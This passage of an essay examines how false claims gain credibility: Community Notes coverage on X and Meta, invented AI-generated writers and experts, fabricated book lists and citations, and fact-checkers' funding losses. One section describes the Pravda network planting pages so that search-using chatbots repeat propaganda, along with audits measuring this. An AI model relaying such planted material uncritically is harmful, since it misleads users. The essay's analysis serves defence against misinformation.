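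The scoring model treats those notes like the vote-counting note in the example. Writing more or better notes changes little if people in one camp reject any correction of the story. The algorithm is working as intended, since its designers wanted to keep one camp from correcting the other on its own authority. DiResta has supported the idea since 2022, and she still thinks that a correction from ordinary users can reach people who distrust professional fact-checkers. But requiring agreement across camps also means that true corrections go missing on the most partisan subjects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the same complaint before the previous presidential election (CCDH 2024).

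Lowering the threshold for such subjects would bring back the true notes but also let in partisan ones. A better remedy would be to give a disputed post a neutral label that links to the official count while the raters disagree. X would then have to decide which sources count as official, and it designed Community Notes to avoid that kind of decision.

### The midterms on X and Meta

NewsGuard's 93.1 per cent miss rate for false midterm claims on X is a share of posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The Straits Times reports that 13 posts had a note, so the sample must have contained about 188. The posts spread 27 false claims, and 23 of those claims had no note on any post in the sample, which is a miss rate of 85 per cent by claim. The share of posts is closer to what users saw as they scrolled, because one uncorrected claim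 can appear in many posts.

Four of the false claims came from Musk's own account, and none carried a note. Special treatment for the owner could explain this, but so could disagreement among raters. The published ratings would let someone check which notes people had proposed on those posts and how each camp had voted.

Coverage on X improved over the year, but by less than the growth in notes suggests. If election notes grew by the same 86 per cent as all notes, the system of September 2025 would have put notes on about 7 of the 188 posts, a miss rate of 96 per cent instead of 93. That change strengthens verification slightly, provided the false alarm rate did not rise. NewsGuard could not measure false alarms because it collected only false posts. Measuring them would require a sample of true political posts and a count of how many carry a public note that wrongly corrects them.

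Meta's notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads faced their first national election at the same time. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports that Meta built its scheme on X's open-source algorithm, so the same trouble with partisan subjects should affect it. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 public notes from the month before the vote. He had an AI model sort them and agreed with it on 90 per cent of those he checked by hand. He classed 1,669 as political, about 54 a day.

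Some of the notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to bar its professional fact-checkers from reviewing. That is an improvement on the program the notes replaced in the United States. But many notes checked no facts and instead gave opinions or unnecessary context. The raters had evidently agreed that these were helpful, which is all the algorithm requires.

The two systems are closer in volume than their reputations suggest. Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day, a figure that covers only the United States. X averaged about 200 a day worldwide over the seven months that the R Street Institute studied, though it publishes more now. Meta's three platforms have far more users, so a false post there is probably less likely to get a note.

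Nobody outside Meta can calculate a miss rate from the published notes. Meta's public page lists only notes published in the previous 24 hours, so Mantzarlis had to collect them day by day. The page leaves out rejected proposals, ratings and users' requests for notes. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation, said in March that Meta had promised data "on par" with X's. An outside researcher can find the fifty notes that failed in Los Angeles, but only Meta would know if Facebook's raters had blocked fifty accurate notes about the same rumour.

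## How false statements gain credibility by passing through trusted channels

A false statement is laundered when it gains credibility because a trusted channel repeats it and readers can no longer see where it came from. The term comes from money laundering, in which criminals pass illegal income through legitimate businesses to make it look like ordinary earnings. Newspapers, encyclopedias and chatbots often repeat a statement without showing where they got it, so readers judge it by the reputation of whoever repeated it. A Community Notes rater, by contrast, can see who posted a claim and which sources a note cites.

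### Errors, lies and laundering

If the mayor says the library will close in May and a reporter mishears and writes March, the reporter has made an error. A reporter who knows the library is staying open and writes that it is closing is lying. An editor who prints every complaint about the library and none of the praise misleads readers with true statements, which is biased selection. In each case the fault lies entirely with the newspaper, and readers know whom to blame.

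Laundering a false claim takes at least two steps. For example, an anonymous blogger claims that the library is closing, the newspaper repeats the claim without mentioning the blog, and a council candidate then quotes the newspaper. The candidate's audience thinks a reporter confirmed the closure, but the reporter only read the blog. The blogger may have been lying, joking or mistaken, and everyone who repeated the claim may have believed it.

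False statements gain credibility when readers treat copies as independent confirmations. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a newspaper is nine times as likely to print such a claim if it is true. One report should raise the probability of the claim to 90 per cent. If three newspapers each checked it independently, the odds would be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 90 per cent. If the third copied an anonymous blog, all three reports together provide no more evidence than the blog. Readers can't distinguish these cases without knowing where the reports came from.

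### A minister's eleventh name

On 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economy minister, someone added "Wilhelm" to the ten first names in his Wikipedia entry to see if anyone would notice. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that Bild, a mass-circulation daily, ran the wrong name on its front page the next morning. Spiegel Online and many other news outlets also used it.

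A Wikipedia editor then removed the name, but someone else put it back and cited a press story, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009). The story was a Spiegel Online article that quoted the minister giving his full name. A reader's summary on the technology forum Slashdot, *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, suggests that the quotation may have been real but that the journalist had looked up the names on Wikipedia. In this kind of circular citation, an entry supplies a false fact to the press, and the press report then becomes the evidence for the entry.

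Spiegel Online could have caught the mistake by checking a report it already had from the news agency DPA, which gave the name correctly. It admitted that the writer had checked only Wikipedia, and blamed time pressure. The corrections came within days, but mainly because the prankster confessed in a media blog.

Other circular errors have lasted for years. In 2009 someone gave the wrong release year, 1991, in the Wikipedia entry for a Casio digital watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. People who asked primary sources were repeatedly told that the year was 1989, but Wikipedia's editors treated the BBC as more reliable. The correct year was permanently restored only in 2019, after an American television station reported on the error.

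Wikipedia at least publicly records the time of every edit, so anyone can check that "Wilhelm" appeared there before the newspapers printed it. A chatbot's answer to one user leaves no such public record.

### Contributors who do not exist

AI makes it easy to invent a writer with a portrait, a career and finished articles. In May 2025 the technology magazine Wired removed a feature by "Margaux Blanchard" about couples who marry in online worlds such as Minecraft. The feature quoted several people who do not appear to exist. In August Press Gazette, a trade publication for British journalism, reported that Business Insider had also removed articles under that name, and that Index on Censorship was withdrawing one (Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*). SFGate, a San Francisco news site, soon did the same.

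According to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Wired's managers later explained how the piece had got through. The pitch suited the magazine perfectly, and the writer answered editing notes promptly and pleasantly. But the article was not properly fact-checked or read by a more senior editor, as a first-time contributor's work normally should be. Days after publication, the writer could not supply the details that the payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the text through two AI-detection tools, which both classified it as probably human-written. Wired concluded that the story was a fabrication only after examining its details more closely and exchanging more emails with the writer.

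Each publication that accepted Blanchard's work made the next one more likely to accept it. She sent one editor, who turned her down, two scholarly papers as samples of her work, with her name pasted over the real authors' names. He noticed a different surname at the top of the later pages. Once Wired had published her, she no longer needed forged samples. The editor said he might have been fooled if he had already seen her name in well-known publications.

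An invented writer can be turned down by most editors and still get published. Suppose ten editors receive the same pitch and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of spotting the deception. The chance that all ten spot it is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of 10), so the writer will probably get an article published. That article makes the next pitch more convincing, because other editors can take it as a sign that the writer is real.

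Editors who asked for specifics did better. One described to Blanchard a hypothetical person a story might feature, and she replied that she would interview that person. Jacob Furedi, another editor she had pitched to, found that the town in her proposal did not exist and told Press Gazette, according to The Mill, a Manchester news publisher. Business Insider later removed 38 essays published under various names. According to Slashdot's summary, a Washington Post investigation linked the supposed author of one of them to someone using the Blanchard name.

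The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit newsroom, had a similar experience after publishing an opinion column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026. Its editor, Kevin Edwards, noticed nothing wrong until the author sent an invoice under a different name. He then found that the author's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. An editor at a company listed on the author's résumé had already detected the same person's deception before publishing anything. Edwards checked other recent submissions and found a batch of unpublished AI-generated columns by other invented authors.

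Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI in journalism* that payment exposed both writers. A person can invent a portrait and a career in minutes, but a payment system requires details that match bank or tax records. This gives the publisher some independent evidence of the writer's identity, but in both cases it came too late, after the articles had been published. It also tests only whether writers are who they claim to be, so it would not have exposed Claas Relotius, who fabricated stories for Der Spiegel under his own name.

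Newsrooms could easily check writers' identities before publication, but evidently many still don't. In September 2026 several Canadian websites took down articles by "Daniel Robson" because they could not verify his identity and believed AI had probably generated him (Kestler-D'Amours 2026, *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona*). In the same month technology sites removed work by writers they could not verify, and Press Gazette questioned four more prolific bylines in cryptocurrency news (Waugh 2026, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*).

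Publishers can also fabricate material themselves. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* (November 2026) describes an investigation by the website Futurism into a company run by three Australian brothers. The company bought dozens of legitimate news publications and filled them with thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with made-up credentials. It later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". The company did not have to persuade editors one at a time, as Blanchard did, because it bought publications whose reputations real journalists had built.

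### Experts who do not exist

Invented experts can get into a newspaper more easily than invented writers because they aren't paid, so they never deal with the accounts department. Press Gazette has named more than 50 apparently non-existent experts, who appeared more than 1,000 times in the British press (Waugh (2026), in *Named*). One was Barbara Santini, a supposed psychiatrist for a website that sells sex toys. A public relations agent supplied her comments through services where journalists ask for people to quote (Waugh (2025), in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*).

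The usual motive is search ranking. Google treats a link from a newspaper as a sign that a site is worth visiting, so a plumbing company or a shop gains if an article quotes its "expert" and links to its site. Appearing in the newspaper also makes both the advice and the business seem more credible.

For *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), Press Gazette checked 50 articles quoting experts from each of five British titles. In 24 of the 250 articles, or about 10 per cent, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or had no name. This rate cannot be applied to the British press as a whole, because all five titles had published such material before and the researchers searched for phrases such as "expert warns". Not everyone on such a list is invented. Press Gazette removed one spokeswoman for a dating website after the company defended her, having earlier found that a member of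 the company's staff wrote the comments. Others were certainly invented, such as Jessie Chambers, a much-quoted writer whose travel company admitted that she was "an editorial byline and representative voice".

This trade existed before AI and relied on reporters who needed a quotation quickly and did not check who was speaking. AI has made the supply much larger. Pressflow, a British service that connects journalists with experts, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge of sign-ups because it doubted they were authentic. Qwoted, an American competitor, has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts for being untraceable, using AI to write or commenting outside their field, according to Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*.

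Looking someone up online no longer shows that they exist. Adam Penenberg caught Stephen Glass because he could find no trace of the company in Glass's story. But "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", an art therapist, had appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months, including in Tom's Guide on the benefits of sunlight and in Forbes on arranging a home office, before Press Gazette investigated her (Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*). Press Gazette found no sign of a practice, and her online profiles all led back to a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. She did not reply to requests to verify her identity, and Qwoted removed her.

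The thirty articles a reporter would have found by searching for Nicolaou's name were all copies of one source, though they made Nicolaou better documented than most real art therapists. A useful check is to look for information that neither the person nor their employer supplied, such as an entry in a professional register or a thesis in a university library. A reporter could also phone a clinic where the therapist claims to have worked, using a number from the telephone directory.

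### Books and references that do not exist

The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books on 15 May 2025, and the Chicago Sun-Times printed it on 18 May (Hershberger, 2025, *Newspapers Run Fake Summer Reading List*). Only five of the books were real, according to an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2025). The list credited Isabel Allende with a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams* and Percival Everett with *The Rainmakers*, neither of which exists. It also included real books such as Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*.

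A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had produced the list with AI. He sold it to King Features, a Hearst-owned company that supplies ready-made pages to newspapers, and King Features licensed it to the papers. Buscaglia told 404 Media that he had no excuse for missing the mistakes (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). Futurism reported him saying that he normally checked AI material but had not done so this time. He told NPR by email that the newspapers trusted the content they bought, and he accepted all the blame (WBHM, *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). King Features fired him (Bauder, 2025, *Fictional fiction*).

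Buscaglia's apology understates the newspapers' responsibility. The list had no byline, so readers saw it under the newspaper's name and could not tell that a model, a freelancer and a syndication company had handled it first. Each buyer could assume that the seller had checked it. Looking up two titles at random would have exposed the list about 90 per cent of the time, since only 5 of the 15 were real. Nobody at either newspaper seems to have caught the fake titles before printing. A book podcaster posted a photograph of the page, and the novelist Rachael King shared it.

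Hallucinated references in scholarship are rarer and harder to find by sampling. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted for 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, or about 1 per cent of the papers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. If a paper lists 50 references and two are false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19 per cent chance of finding a false one. Software can look up all 50 in a minute, so conferences have little reason not to require it.

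Once a journal or conference accepts a paper, its reference list becomes a trusted source of citations. Another author can copy a fabricated reference from it without looking up the work, and the reference then appears in two reviewed papers. Checking that the cited work exists catches this error, but someone has to read the work to catch a real paper cited for something it doesn't show.

Courts are better placed to find false references because opposing lawyers have a motive to look up every case. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on AI hallucinations in filings, which held several hundred decisions by the end of 2025. The database undercounts these hallucinations because it can include only those that somebody noticed.

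A false statement is more dangerous in a judge's order because it carries the authority of the court. Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reports one such case, and also reports that judges in the state have punished lawyers for using AI, while there is little accountability when a judge's office is at fault. Interim guidance from a federal court task force advises attorneys to review and independently verify everything AI generates, which would also have been useful advice for the judge's chambers.

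### Planted pages in chatbot answers

Chatbots that search the web can also lend credibility to falsehoods planted online for them to find. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in many languages. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them, so researchers suspected they were meant for the software that collects web pages for search engines and AI companies.

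In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, asking about each story in three wordings, for 450 answers in all. About a third of the answers (roughly 150) repeated the falsehood, and 56 linked directly to the network's pages. More than 90 of the answers that repeated a falsehood therefore had no link to the network. Some of those chatbots may have found the same story elsewhere, so the audit does not show how much the network itself contributed.

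Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less repetition in an academic test published in August 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Of the 416 answers they collected from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, only 5 per cent repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the claims were disputed. The researchers blamed gaps in good sources. When reliable outlets have written nothing about a claim, the search may find only planted pages.

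The two tests' results differ partly because they used different questions. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or tried to get the chatbot to write it up. This method tests whether a chatbot can be misled, but it is a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. In NewsGuard's later test with NPR, chatbots rarely left false foreign stories unchallenged, which suggests that the problem has shrunk.

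The evidence favours the explanation that chatbots repeat the network's claims because good sources on the subject are missing, rather than because the network has planted so many pages. In the study by Morgan Wack and others, models rejected false narratives more often when a certified fact-checker had addressed them. But propagandists can choose subjects that good sources haven't covered, for example by inventing a secret laboratory in a village that no reporter has visited. Fact-checkers who block AI companies' software from their sites may make these gaps in coverage larger.

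AI-written encyclopedias can fill gaps in the sources available to chatbots. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. It did so mostly on obscure subjects, such as who owns an Iranian conglomerate, where ordinary readers are least able to spot a mistake. It did not cite Grokipedia when reporters asked about well-known falsehoods.

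A citation to an encyclopedia suggests that people have reviewed the information. If Grok wrote the entry, one model's output is being used to support another's, and both models may make the same mistakes. ChatGPT's nine citations of Grokipedia do not show that it gave nine wrong answers, and many Grokipedia entries closely follow Wikipedia. Still, a circular citation could now form without any human writer if Grok wrote a false entry, a chatbot repeated it on a website, and Grok later used that website as a source.

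### Laundering that nobody intends

Most people in these cases passed on a falsehood they believed. A model can also pass on a falsehood without any intent to deceive. Because it keeps no record of where it learned a claim, it can repeat a rumour as confidently as an official report.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about twenty published papers, although no such technique exists. In 2025, researchers in Australia traced it to papers from the 1950s that a scanning program had misread by joining words from neighbouring columns. The phrase entered the text that companies use to train language models, and some models began to reproduce it as if it were a real method. Some of the published papers probably contain it because of a mistranslation from Persian. Publication in scientific journals gave the error credibility, though nobody had set out to deceive anyone.

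Models can also obscure how closely a statement follows its source. The quotation that The New York Times wrongly attributed to Pierre Poilievre began as an AI summary of his views, and the quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book may have changed during editing with AI. In both cases, quotation marks presented new wording as a real person's exact words.

Newspapers did much the same long before AI, as the minister's extra name shows, and so did governments. Around 2002, intelligence agencies in several countries passed on forged documents about uranium from Niger, and officials mistook the repeated reports for independent confirmation.

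The objection is right about that, but AI could still make laundering worse. Producing something that looks checked now takes much less work. A forger used to need a day to write a plausible feature and some nerve to present it in person, and Glass had to make fake business cards. Now one person can send hundreds of editors tailored pitches under dozens of names. A copied newspaper story can also usually be traced to an earlier printed version, but an answer that a model generates without looking up sources has no earlier version to trace.

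AI also improves on the old press in some ways. A chatbot that links to its sources lets readers follow a claim back a step, which few printed newspapers did. Software can trace chains of copying that people wouldn't have time to follow. An agent like Mike Caulfield's, which traced a doctored picture to its original, could search for the earliest appearance of a name or statistic and show which later articles copied it. AI probably increases the number of false statements that enter circulation, but makes the ones that somebody doubts easier to trace.

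### Breaking the chain

The most useful safeguard is a link to the original speech, register entry or data set rather than to another article about it. Dates also help an editor decide which sources can count. Any article published after "Wilhelm" entered Wikipedia on 8 February 2009 could have copied the name from there, so the entry needed support from an earlier document or from an article whose writer had shown where the name came from. The rule works equally well for a suspicious expert. A reporter can ignore every article published since the expert's first comment and see what evidence remains, which in Nicolaou's case seems to have been none.

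A quotation needs a date and an occasion. The Times article placed Poilievre's remark in a March speech, so the Bluesky reader who exposed it had only one month's speeches to search. If the attribution had been only "Poilievre has said," she would have had to search his whole career. An editor can insist on the day and place before publication and then check the quotation against the recording.

Newsrooms can build this requirement into their software. At a conference on AI and journalism in May 2026, Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole of The New York Times described tools that prevent unsupported claims from appearing as verified ones, according to Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026*. Such a tool could put quotation marks only around words that an ordinary text search finds in the linked transcript, so that a summary could not appear as a direct quotation. At the same conference,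 Hilke Schellmann and Loreben Tuquero recommended calling sources back and checking quotations against documents, among other steps.

AI detection, which was also on their list, is a weaker safeguard. Two detectors cleared the invented feature that Wired published, and a real expert may use AI to polish a true comment. At best, a detector helps an editor determine who wrote the words, not whether the wedding took place.

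Corrections need to reach the copies of a false statement, but they usually don't. Wired removed its Blanchard article in May 2025, but Business Insider and the culture magazine Cone left theirs online until Press Gazette contacted them in August. A private warning to other editors in May could have gotten those articles removed three months earlier. Similarly, the editor who had already caught the Mississippi columnist didn't share information that Edwards needed, and Edwards found it only by searching.

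Press Gazette keeps a public list of suspect experts and brands, and Reach, the publisher of the Daily Mirror, has made a directory of trusted public relations companies. Such lists spread a correction quickly, but they harm a wrongly listed person just as fast, so whoever runs one has to answer complaints. Reach says it has recently received fake quotes even from agencies it had trusted, so an agency's place in the directory can't replace a call to the expert.

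A syndication company can correct copies more easily than a newspaper can, because it knows which clients bought the page. It cannot recall printed supplements, but it can write to every buyer the same day and ask them to print a notice. Chatbots are harder to correct. One that searches the web may pick up a correction as soon as the page changes, if the publisher replaces the false text with an explanation at the same address instead of silently deleting it. If the page is deleted, any copies on other sites become the best available source. Publishers cannot remove a falsehood from a model's training data, so the correction has to be prominent enough for the model to find when someone asks.

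## Whether AI weakens the human checking it depends on

A chatbot can repeat a correction only if someone has found the error and published the facts. The argument that AI weakens human checking starts from this dependence and has four premises.

1. AI checkers rely on reporting and fact-checks that people produced.
2. AI takes away the money and readers that pay for that work.
3. People who let AI do their checking lose the skill to do it themselves.
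4. Institutions go on claiming to check after they have stopped doing most of it.

If all four are true, verification will get worse while the number of published verdicts keeps rising. If AI could establish every fact without human help, the closure of fact-checking organisations would matter much less. If AI relies on these organisations without harming them, that reliance does not weaken verification.

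### What AI checkers use

Links in X's Community Notes show some of AI's dependence on human checking. The R Street Institute counted about 67,700 links in notes by AI accounts. The sites they cited most included Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and the fact-checkers Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check, part of the French news agency. Human contributors linked more often to pages on X and to a service that detects cryptocurrency scams.

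A link doesn't prove that the AI writer needed that source. AI accounts have a reason to cite well-known names, because raters reward such citations. They also cited American statistical agencies at a higher rate than people did. Those agencies depend on human work too, but newspapers don't fund it, and for a claim about unemployment an agency's own table is better evidence than a news story about it.

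Morgan Wack and others found that models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 per cent of the rest, which gives a rough idea of how much fact-checks help. At those rates, if fact-checkers had addressed 60 of every 100 false stories in circulation, the models would reject about 86 of the 100. If fact-checkers had addressed only 30, the models would reject about 81, and the share getting through would rise from 14 to 19 per cent. The real loss may be smaller, since fact-checkers may choose stories that are easy to refute.

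Losing reporters would do more damage than losing fact-checkers. An agent can often redo a fact-check from existing records, as Mike Caulfield's did when it looked up a video game's release date, but it cannot visit a village as a reporter can. Renée DiResta's election bot sometimes had to wait for a journalist to publish what an official had already said.

Human fact-checkers also reuse one another's work. Caulfield describes most fact-checking as rehashing, and some of the photographs his agent handled had been debunked ten years earlier. Old fact-checks would therefore stay useful for years even if nobody wrote new ones. AI checkers would still do well on recurring hoaxes but slowly get worse on new claims, and a test made up of old claims would not detect the decline.

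### Where the money went

In 2024 Meta was the largest source of income for fact-checking organisations. Since 2016 its programme has paid certified organisations to rate posts that may be false. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, explains that Meta can then show a post to fewer people, add context and notify those who shared it. Nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active worldwide, took part in early 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census*.

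Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme in January 2025, saying that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" (quoted by the Australian university UTS, 2025). Notes written by volunteers replaced the programme that spring.

The programme has continued elsewhere, though perhaps not for long. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where 14 organisations take part in the programme. The notes stay hidden during the test and the fact-checkers keep working. Once Meta is confident in the notes, it intends to publish them and phase out the fact-checkers there. It has set no date, and the test excludes Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta has announced no change for other countries.

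Meta's Oversight Board had advised against introducing notes in countries with high polarisation, long conflicts or a history of organised disinformation. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers, objected that Meta's Latin American test includes Nicaragua, which has abolished elections, and Venezuela (Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026)). The notes also do less than the programme they would replace. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note has no effect on who can see a post or how widely people can share it.

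Google withdrew funding too. In 2024 it provided more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income, directly or through funds it supports, and in October 2025 Full Fact announced that all of this had ended. Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and is probably publishing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier, according to its head of public affairs in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026). Its income still rose to £3.05 million in 2025, helped by charitable trusts and about 2,000 monthly donors, according to Full Fact's *Funding*. But that total includes about £360,000 from Google and its charitable fund, so 2026 will be harder. UTS reports that Google also stopped funding AAP FactCheck in Australia.

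In mid-2025 Google stopped using ClaimReview in its search results. ClaimReview is code that fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines can display the claim and the verdict. Fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles with it, according to Poynter (2025). Google called the change a minor cleanup that had no effect on traffic. A few months later Full Fact did a small survey of how its articles appeared in Google's results. In 10 to 15 per cent of searches, the text Google displayed suggested that Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion (Full Fact, *Google Search is vandalising the internet*, 2025). The survey doesn't show whether this happened less often when Google still used ClaimReview.

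The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), the most recent survey of the profession, covers 141 organisations in 71 countries that responded in February 2026. Revenue had fallen at 45.3 per cent of them, while full-time staff had shrunk at 38.3 per cent and grown at 23.4 per cent. Some 76 per cent described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3 per cent of revenue, down from 45.5 per cent a year earlier. Organisations also covered fewer subjects, and the share checking claims about climate science fell from 75.2 to 55.5 per cent.

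Fewer projects have closed than these figures might suggest. Ryan counted more than 30 projects that stopped in 2025 and 10 that started. The total number of projects has dropped about 6 per cent from its peak of 464 in 2024, though a project that has lost half its staff still counts as one.

### How much of this AI caused

| Loss | Main reported cause | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's American programme | Politics | None visible, since volunteers replaced the fact-checkers |
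| Google's money for Full Fact | Politics, according to Full Fact | Unclear, though much of the money paid for AI tools |
| Google's fact-check labels | Google says it was simplifying its results page | Possibly indirect |
| American aid for media abroad | The end of USAID, the government's aid agency | None reported |
| Logically Facts, an Irish fact-checker | Lost income from Meta and TikTok | None reported |
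| The Washington Post's Fact Checker column | The paper did not replace its writer, who took a buyout | None reported |

The case that politics caused Google's withdrawal rests on an accusation by Full Fact (2025), which thinks that Google and other American companies felt a need to please the Trump administration but gives no direct evidence of Google's motives. The timing of the losses is also evidence against AI as the cause. The number of fact-checking projects grew steadily until 2022, when growth slowed sharply, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. The first large net loss came in 2025, after Meta's announcement.

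The loss of advertising revenue came earlier and mainly hurt newspapers. The Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about 49 billion dollars in 2005 to under 10 billion in 2022. Much of that business went to search engines and social platforms, and language models played no part in the shift.

AI has a clearer effect on readers. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Part of the gap may exist because the summaries appear more often on searches that need no click. AI summaries have also become more common since then.

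In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of fact-checkers, 62 per cent reported a larger audience in 2025 than in 2024 and 13.9 per cent a smaller one. Much of the growth came from short videos on other companies' platforms, and revenue fell despite it.

AI companies have not made up the loss. Only 2.9 per cent of the organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5 per cent, although most let AI companies' software collect their pages. The R Street Institute estimated that AI notes on X could save between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional fact-checking labour. Those notes rely heavily on professional fact-checkers and news agencies, but under X's rules the cited outlets get no share of any saving.

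AI also adds to fact-checkers' work, since nearly half of the organisations called fake images, video and audio made with AI a major challenge. So the second premise mostly does not explain why fact-checkers lost money in 2025. It is more plausible as a prediction, because an organisation that loses platform funding now has to replace it while AI summaries draw readers away from its website.

### Whether checkers lose the skill

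The best field evidence that people lose a skill by relying on AI comes from Polish hospitals. Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After that, doctors had the software for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

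*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

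The software may still not be the cause. The doctors may have been more rushed in the later period, for which the study covers 1,382 examinations, with and without the software, against 795 in the earlier one. Even with the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Such software usually raises the detection rate in trials, so workload or a change in the patients probably explains part of the fall.

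The comparison with fact-checking is also weak because the work is different. An endoscopist repeats one visual search many times a day, and the software performs the same search. A fact-checker reads documents, works out who would know, telephones them and judges whether they are telling the truth. The hospital result might apply to reading drafts for details that look wrong, since the software does that too. It is a poor guide to telephoning, which the software doesn't do. Checkers would lose that skill only if they made fewer calls, which is up to their editors.

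Beginners may lose more than experts by relying on AI. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some students a chatbot while they practised mathematics. On an exam without the chatbot, those students did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Junior checkers learn by looking things up, and 77.4 per cent of fact-checking organisations now use AI for research, its most common use there. Caulfield could judge his agent's work because he already knew how to check a photograph, but somebody who starts in 2027 may never have checked one without an agent.

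Nobody seems to have measured how well fact-checkers work unaided before and after adopting AI, so the third premise is plausible but untested. A newsroom could test it as the Polish hospitals did, by switching the software off on certain days and counting the errors that checkers find.

### Keeping the label

Meta's notes seem to be an example of the fourth premise. Meta says it labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the fact-checking programme. But Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked, compared with 20.5 per cent of similar posts on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the IFCN, told him she feared the scheme has the "outward appearance of correcting falsehoods" while the most important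 claims go uncorrected.

Both sets of figures can be right because volunteers and professionals choose different posts. Meta also points out that its scheme is newer than X's. But even without AI, a company can report more labels than ever while correcting few of the claims that professionals considered worth checking.

In 1996 Newsweek offered its fact-checkers a buyout or a new job as "reporter-researchers", who checked parts of stories and also reported, and it left much of the checking to the writers. An editor said the change was not made to save money and that the former checkers were happier. In May 1997 a special issue on children told parents that five-month-old babies could feed themselves zwieback, a hard biscuit, and chunks of raw carrot, which could have choked them. Newsweek recalled several hundred thousand copies. The magazine said a copy editor working on two articles at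 once had introduced the error.

Craig Silverman tells this story in Poynter (2012). Time reduced its checking in the same period, and its chief of reporters called the decision "entirely budgetary". Within months, she admitted that the magazine had made bad errors that the old system would have prevented. Silverman's book on media errors mistakenly said that Time had closed its research department, and he repeated this when he published the excerpt. He corrected it after learning that the department still existed.

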